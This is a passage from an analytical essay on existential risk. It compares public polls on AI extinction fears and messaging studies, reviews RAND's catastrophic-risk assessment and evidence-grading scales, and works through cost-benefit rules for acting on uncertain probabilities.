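Concern does not necessarily lead to action. In October, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find out which would most encourage people to sign a petition or contact a representative (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Each participant saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about existential risk did worst overall.

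Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to concrete dangers rather than abstract ones, but their results fit several other explanations. Losing a job is more concrete than extinction, but it is also more likely, closer in time and more familiar. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly better than those about existential risk. Both describe catastrophes, but the weapons kill by known means, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of a known mechanism. The researchers suspect, though, that current worries about security helped. A vivid story can also fail. One mental health message, written in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the average for its whole theme.

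The researchers work for campaign and policy organisations and had argued for messages about everyday harms before presenting the test. This doesn't justify rejecting the ranking, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment. The experiment also measured what people found compelling, not what they thought would happen.

A longer explanation may move people more than a headline. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event consisted of a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. Afterwards, the median attendee put the probability of extinction or severe loss of human power at 70% if AI development continued unimpeded. Of the people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate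 and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

We would expect this pattern if the newcomers were hearing about routes to catastrophe for the first time and the experts had already taken them into account, but also if newcomers are easier to persuade of anything. There was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and Nate Soares co-wrote both the book and the survey. The groups were also small, with 89 people in total.

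None of these studies directly tests whether a concrete mechanism makes an AI catastrophe more believable, and no published experiment appears to have done so. A direct test would tell all participants, from the same source, that AI might cause human extinction, but give only some of them the steps by which it could happen. Everyone would then estimate the chance of extinction from AI by any route. The researchers would also need to ask beforehand which routes people had already thought of, to distinguish those who learned something from those who were swayed by a story.

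### AI beside other dangers in the polls

Polls that ask people to compare hazards consistently put AI below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 Americans in August 2025 which dangers on a list, if any, were "the most likely to cause human extinction", and let them choose up to three. In an earlier survey, reported in El Baz and Park's *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad* (2023), 3,242 Americans chose the one threat to humanity that concerned them most. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) asked people in Britain to name, without a list, the three factors most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years.

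| Danger | YouGov: up to three from a list | El Baz and Park: one from a list | Rethink Priorities: three, no list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 55% | 37% | 42% |
| Climate change | 34% | 30% | 58% |
| Pandemic | 26% | 16% | 37% |
| Asteroid | 22% | 3% or less | Not reported separately |
| AI | 16% | 14% | 9% |

When YouGov repeated its question in September 2025, 12% chose AI, just below the 14% who chose "a religious apocalypse". The four-point drop for AI is near the limit of what sampling error could produce, and this time the question followed a series about God and the end of the world.

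The public's ranking of dangers does not follow the quality of the evidence. Nuclear war leads both American polls, although asteroids have the best record and the clearest mechanism. This is not necessarily a mistake, because good evidence about asteroids has shown that the risk is tiny. AI's position in the polls is harder to reconcile with the views of the experts in the 2022 tournament, who thought it more likely to cause extinction than nuclear weapons or pathogens. Most of the dangers the public chooses most often are familiar from history or the news, as one would expect if people choose what they can most easily picture.

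Political loyalty strongly affects whether people believe in some hazards. In August 2025, 56% of Democrats but only 12% of Republicans included climate change among the likeliest causes of extinction. Both groups live in the same country and have access to the same climate science, so neither the historical record nor the mechanism can explain the gap. Whom they trust probably explains more of it. For AI, the figures were 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans, so the parties had not yet divided over it in the same way.

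Polls that ask only about AI produce much larger numbers, which vary with the question. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% of the 1,770 Americans in an October 2025 YouGov poll said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. That result is compatible with the earlier YouGov survey, in which 12% chose AI. Someone can think that AI is likely to destroy humanity and that three other things are more likely to, although that is a very pessimistic view.

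Three polls from 2026 also asked about AI separately. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes the first. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports the second, which the research firm Public First ran for Politico. The third is the Quinnipiac poll.

| Poll | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | 27% think it likely that AI will cause human extinction |
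| Politico, in The Blaze, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | 17% think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% see a significant risk and 26% a moderate one |
| Quinnipiac, in Al-Ahed News, September 2026 | 1,202 adults | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |

These polls used different wording, so their results don't show a rise from 27% to 73% in four months. A person who puts the chance at 5% could reasonably say that the danger is not "likely" but is a "moderate risk", and that they are "concerned" about it. Public First and Quinnipiac also did their interviews in a month when current and former AI researchers were warning in the news that AI could kill everyone. To measure the effect of that news, a pollster would have had to ask the same question before and after it.

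General pessimism raises all these figures. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) reports a survey by social psychologists in which a third of US respondents expected the world to end in their lifetimes. In YouGov's 2023 poll, one in ten Americans was concerned about all nine listed causes of extinction, including an alien invasion. Some people who say that AI will destroy humanity would probably say much the same about any other danger a poll listed.

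Few people act as though they believe the higher figures. Only 6% of voters in the poll that Jain describes named AI as one of their two most important issues, so nearly everyone who thought extinction likely considered two other problems more pressing. They may feel powerless to prevent it, or they may use "likely" loosely. They do support measures that require no personal sacrifice. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and more than 90% thought it at least somewhat important for the country to set up guardrails for AI, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

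## How official assessments grade their evidence

Disaster planners often have to cover asteroids, pandemics and AI in one document, although each rests on a different kind of evidence. In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the risk from such hazards over the next 30 years. The agencies asked RAND to do the assessment, which Willis and colleagues published in 2024.

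### RAND's six hazards

The act called for estimates of likelihood only where they were feasible and credible. The table summarizes what Willis and colleagues wrote about each hazard's likelihood and the evidence for it.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | An object 30 m wide hits about every 100 years, 300 m every 100,000 years, 3 km every 10 million years | Geological record and telescope observations |
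| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen; limited on when, where and with what global effects |
| Climate change | 2°C of warming is likely; the chance of more than 4°C is below 1% | Robust for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades and tipping points |
| Pandemics | No figure | Strong that natural pandemics will increase; little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
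| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less predictable |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |

One entry for nuclear war covers what the weapons do, and the other covers whether anyone will use them. Physicists understand the weapons' effects, but that knowledge doesn't help estimate the chance of their use. A reader who saw only the right-hand column might think the evidence on nuclear war was fairly good.

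Individual figures can also be wrong even when the evidence about a hazard is good. The table's rate for 30-metre asteroids is about ten times the rate Nesvorný and colleagues calculated from telescope surveys. The number of papers on a hazard isn't a reliable guide to the quality of the evidence either. The RAND team's search of one database found 88 papers on catastrophic risk from AI and 16 on supervolcanoes.

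A separate chart avoids some of these problems by splitting the hazards into parts. Natural pandemics are in the half with better evidence, and deliberate pandemics are in the half with worse evidence. Willis and colleagues placed each item by judgement, so the chart is only a rough ranking. Their literature search ended in September 2023, before most of the recent experiments on AI systems. These have improved the evidence on single steps towards a loss of control, but they would not provide a likelihood for the table.

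### Why RAND did not lead with probabilities

Willis and colleagues decided against centring their assessment on probabilities because the evidence for several of the hazards was too limited. AI is new, supereruptions are rare and long past, and scientists understand extreme climate change poorly. Willis and colleagues expected to have low confidence in a probability from any source for such risks for the foreseeable future. The National Academies were similarly doubtful about an overall figure for nuclear war.

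They also argued that ranking such different hazards by probability would hide more than it revealed. This is less convincing, because governments have to divide their money between hazards, and the team makes comparisons of its own. It concludes that global catastrophic risk as a whole has been rising and will probably keep rising for the next decade. Since the team also says that the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes may fall, it can reach that conclusion only by judging that any such fall would be smaller than the increases in other risks.

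The team used storylines, as some researchers call them, in place of probabilities. For each hazard, it described how the harm could happen, what the consequences would be, what people could do, and how good the evidence was at each point. The consequences included damage to ecosystems, governments and human well-being as well as deaths.

The worked example is a severe solar storm that knocks out electricity grids. A government could harden the equipment, install controls that switch the grid off when a warning arrives, stockpile large transformers, which take a long time to make, or store food for people left without power. Each measure acts at a different stage of the disaster. Planners can work this out without knowing how often such storms occur, but they would need to know that to decide how many transformers to buy.

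Willis and colleagues argue that one advantage of storylines is that they match the way people think about risk. This is also a reason for caution, because in the Istanbul experiment even professional forecasters gave the more detailed scenario a higher probability. An official who reads a detailed storyline with no probability attached may overestimate how likely it is.

### Low confidence and low probability

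Willis and colleagues warn that low confidence in an estimate means that the current understanding could easily change, not that the event is improbable. Likewise, low confidence that humanity would recover from a collapse of civilisation does not imply high confidence that it would fail to recover.

They grade their confidence in each step that follows a disaster. They have high confidence that humanity can recover from events short of a catastrophe, and that extinction would be permanent. They have medium confidence in their understanding of how people recover from catastrophes, because history offers some examples. They have low confidence about the other steps, such as how a catastrophe leads to collapse or how a collapse leads to extinction. So even for asteroids, where astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact, the evidence about the last steps to extinction is poor.

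Willis and colleagues use two technical terms in a way that could mislead readers. They use "aleatory" for uncertainty about things that scientists know or could find out, and "epistemic" for uncertainty about things that nobody can know, such as the true probability of nuclear war. This is nearly the opposite of standard usage, in which epistemic uncertainty is the kind that research can reduce. They add that research sometimes turns epistemic uncertainty into aleatory uncertainty. An engineer who read that the uncertainty about nuclear war is epistemic would think that more research could reduce it, when the team meant that it could not.

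### Scales for climate and for national emergencies

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, uses separate terms for likelihood and confidence. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%. Confidence ranges from very low to very high and depends on both the quality of the evidence and how far scientists agree about it. Beard and colleagues cite this as a good example for research on existential risk. If NASA's managers had been required to grade their confidence in their estimate of a 1 in 100,000 risk for each Shuttle flight, they would have had to explain what they had based the estimate on.

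Combining evidence and agreement in one grade loses some information. Confidence can be low because hardly anyone has studied a question, or because many people have and still disagree. More research is the obvious response in the first case, but it may not settle the disagreement in the second.

Beard and colleagues point out that the IPCC's models were not designed to study catastrophic outcomes, so these appear as outliers. Scientists then argue over whether an outlier is a real danger or a failure of the model.

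For each hazard in the British government's National Risk Register, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning a severe but plausible one, and put its likelihood in one of five bands. In the 2023 edition, the bands ranged from below 0.2% to above 25%. These were the chances of the scenario happening within five years for accidents and natural disasters, and within two years for deliberate attacks. AI had no scenario or band of its own and was listed among the chronic risks, which are long-running problems rather than sudden emergencies.

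A reasonable worst case is useful for deciding how many hospital beds or generators to have ready. But it deliberately leaves out the most extreme outcomes, which matter most for existential risk.

On both scales, the lowest category covers catastrophic risks with very different probabilities. Over five years, the chance of a supereruption is about 1 in 3,000, and the chance that an undiscovered kilometre-wide asteroid will hit Earth is about 1 in 2.6 million. The first is more than 800 times the second, yet both would fall in the lowest British band. Over a century, both would be "exceptionally unlikely" in the IPCC's terms.

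### Grading the methods

Beard and colleagues graded methods instead of hazards. In a review of 67 published claims, they scored ten ways of producing an estimate on how rigorous they are, how well they handle uncertainty, how easily a small research group could use them, and how useful their results are for policy. The table gives eight of the ten.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
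|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
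| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

The best-known analytical argument is the doomsday argument, which is based on our place in human history. If we are equally likely to be anywhere in the full sequence of human beings, we are unlikely to be among the first 5%, so the number still to be born is probably not vast. Different versions give very different estimates. One puts the chance of humanity dying out within the next 5,100 years at less than 2.5%, and another puts the chance of it dying out within a century at 20%.

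Bayesian networks extend fault trees by letting one failure change the probability of another. The reactor analysts needed this for floods and earthquakes that disable several safety systems at once. Beard and colleagues found no one who had used a Bayesian network to estimate existential risk. Of the sources they reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on someone's opinion, including every source on AI.

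The grades are themselves opinions. Beard and colleagues call their assessment informal and were less sure of some grades than others. Still, a reader who disagrees with a grade can see which criterion to dispute.

They mainly recommended questioning experts in a more structured way, for example with the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Beard and colleagues thought this would suit AI particularly well. Willis and colleagues, at RAND, expected structured questioning to fall short for very new or poorly understood risks.

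The 2022 forecasting tournament supports RAND's doubts, because months of debate did little to bring the experts' and superforecasters' estimates closer together. But structured questioning can be useful even if it doesn't produce agreement. Beard and colleagues describe unpublished interviews in which David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The specialists disputed that this could happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then what such a disease would have to be like. By the end, only one still ruled it out, on the grounds that public health measures would always stop the disease in time. Other people can examine that belief, which they couldn't do with an unexplained estimate of zero. None of the specialists was willing to be quoted, because they thought that discussing such extreme events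 could damage their reputations.

Authors' concern for their reputation also helps explain why so many estimates are hard to check. Beard and colleagues found that many authors cite weak or even discredited figures when better ones exist, and leave out their reasoning and their uncertainty. They suspect that authors fear looking less credible if they admit doubt, or being proved wrong if they show their working. The experiments on public trust suggest that authors overestimate how much admitting doubt would hurt their credibility, at least when they express it as a narrow numerical range.

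### When a number is worth having

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied to the review in 2020 and summarised his argument in the institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He defines the probability of an existential catastrophe as the probability that some event is severe enough to pass a threshold, and this threshold varies between studies. In his reading, Beard and colleagues set it at the collapse of civilisation, although they also included estimates for lesser disasters.

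The choice of threshold can change which hazard looks worst. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill more than a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. A list of "existential risks" that mixes the two thresholds could put either hazard first.

Baum also found that the methods that scored well on rigour, uncertainty and usefulness were hard to use, while the easy ones gave poor results. A small group that wants a figure quickly will therefore tend to produce a bad one. He concludes that analysts should first ask whether anyone needs the figure. If a measure reduces a risk and has no downside, it is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Decision-makers often care more about what they can learn from the analysis than about the final number.

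In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox broadly agreed but argued that researchers could still make some easy improvements in how they choose and apply methods. Stating how uncertain an estimate is takes very little extra work, even with a crude model.

### Acting on poor evidence

Almost all measures have some downside, so governments need a rule for when to act on low-confidence estimates. The philosopher Huw Price argued in 2023 that the greater the possible harm, the less evidence people should need before they take a warning seriously.

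A simple calculation shows why. A precaution that costs C and would certainly prevent a harm H is worth its cost, on average, if the probability of the harm is above

C / H

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion. It is worth taking if the probability of a $10 trillion harm is above 1 in 10,000, or if the probability of a $100 trillion harm is above 1 in 100,000. By Bayes' theorem, a sceptic who starts at 1 in a million would need evidence about 100 times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false to justify the precaution against the $10 trillion harm. For the $100 trillion harm, the evidence would need to be only about ten times as likely.

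If the harm is a thousand trillion dollars, the sceptic needs no evidence at all. The main objection is that anyone who describes a large enough disaster could then dictate policy. The problem is worst for people who count all future lives, because for them extinction would mean the loss of trillions of lives. Willis and colleagues quote the political scientist Joseph Nye's objection that this reasoning sets up a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one".

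One answer is to treat a claim as less probable the more harm it describes, since anyone can add a zero to an estimate. If every tenfold increase in the claimed harm makes the claim at least ten times less probable, exaggeration doesn't raise the expected harm. Real hazards do not always follow this rule. Under the power law that Cirillo and Taleb fitted to epidemics, an epidemic ten times as large is only about four times as rare, so the largest events deserve most of the attention. But that curve is based on 72 recorded epidemics, and someone who merely asserts a larger disaster has no such record to cite.

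It also helps to separate investigating a warning from acting on it. Investigation usually takes few resources, so little evidence is needed to justify it. Astronomers kept observing asteroid 2024 YR4, for example, while space agencies put off planning a mission. Price's argument is most persuasive when applied to investigation.

Planners can also look for measures that do well across the whole range of estimates, rather than try to find the right probability. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this approach for AI, and Willis and colleagues recommend it where research can't remove the uncertainty, as with AI, extreme climate change and deliberate pandemics. Planners imagine many plausible scenarios, test each strategy against all of them and look for the scenarios where it fails.

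The table compares two hypothetical measures for reducing the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. A reporting system costs $100 million and removes 2% of the risk, while a long halt to a technology costs $1 trillion and removes half of it. Each figure in the table is a measure's average benefit minus its cost.

| True probability of catastrophe | Reporting system | Long halt |
|---|---|---|
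| 0.01% | Gains $100 million | Loses $995 billion |
| 1% | Gains $20 billion | Loses $500 billion |
| 10% | Gains $200 billion | Gains $4 trillion |

The reporting system is worth having at every probability in the table, so a government could adopt it without first agreeing on the probability. But if the true figure is 10%, a government that adopts only the reporting system gives up nearly $4 trillion. The halt breaks even at a probability of 2%, and testing against scenarios can't show whether the true figure is above or below that. Someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome might plan for the high end anyway. Alexey Turchin, whom Beard and colleagues cite, would have AI safety planners work from the earliest date at which human-level AI might arrive instead of the median forecast. Planning this way protects against underestimating the danger, but it means paying for the halt even if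 the risk turns out to be tiny.

Better evidence about a hazard does not always give governments more options for dealing with it. Willis and colleagues have a rate for supereruptions but know of no credible way to prevent one. They have no rate for an AI catastrophe, but they list several ways to reduce the likelihood of harm from AI, from testing systems before use to pausing development. They cannot suggest how to recover from an AI catastrophe because they do not know what people would be recovering from.

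A government can also start with cheap measures and say in advance what evidence would make it adopt expensive ones. This works only if the evidence arrives in time. Astronomers can expect years or decades of warning for most large asteroids, but nobody knows how much warning there would be before an AI system escaped human control.
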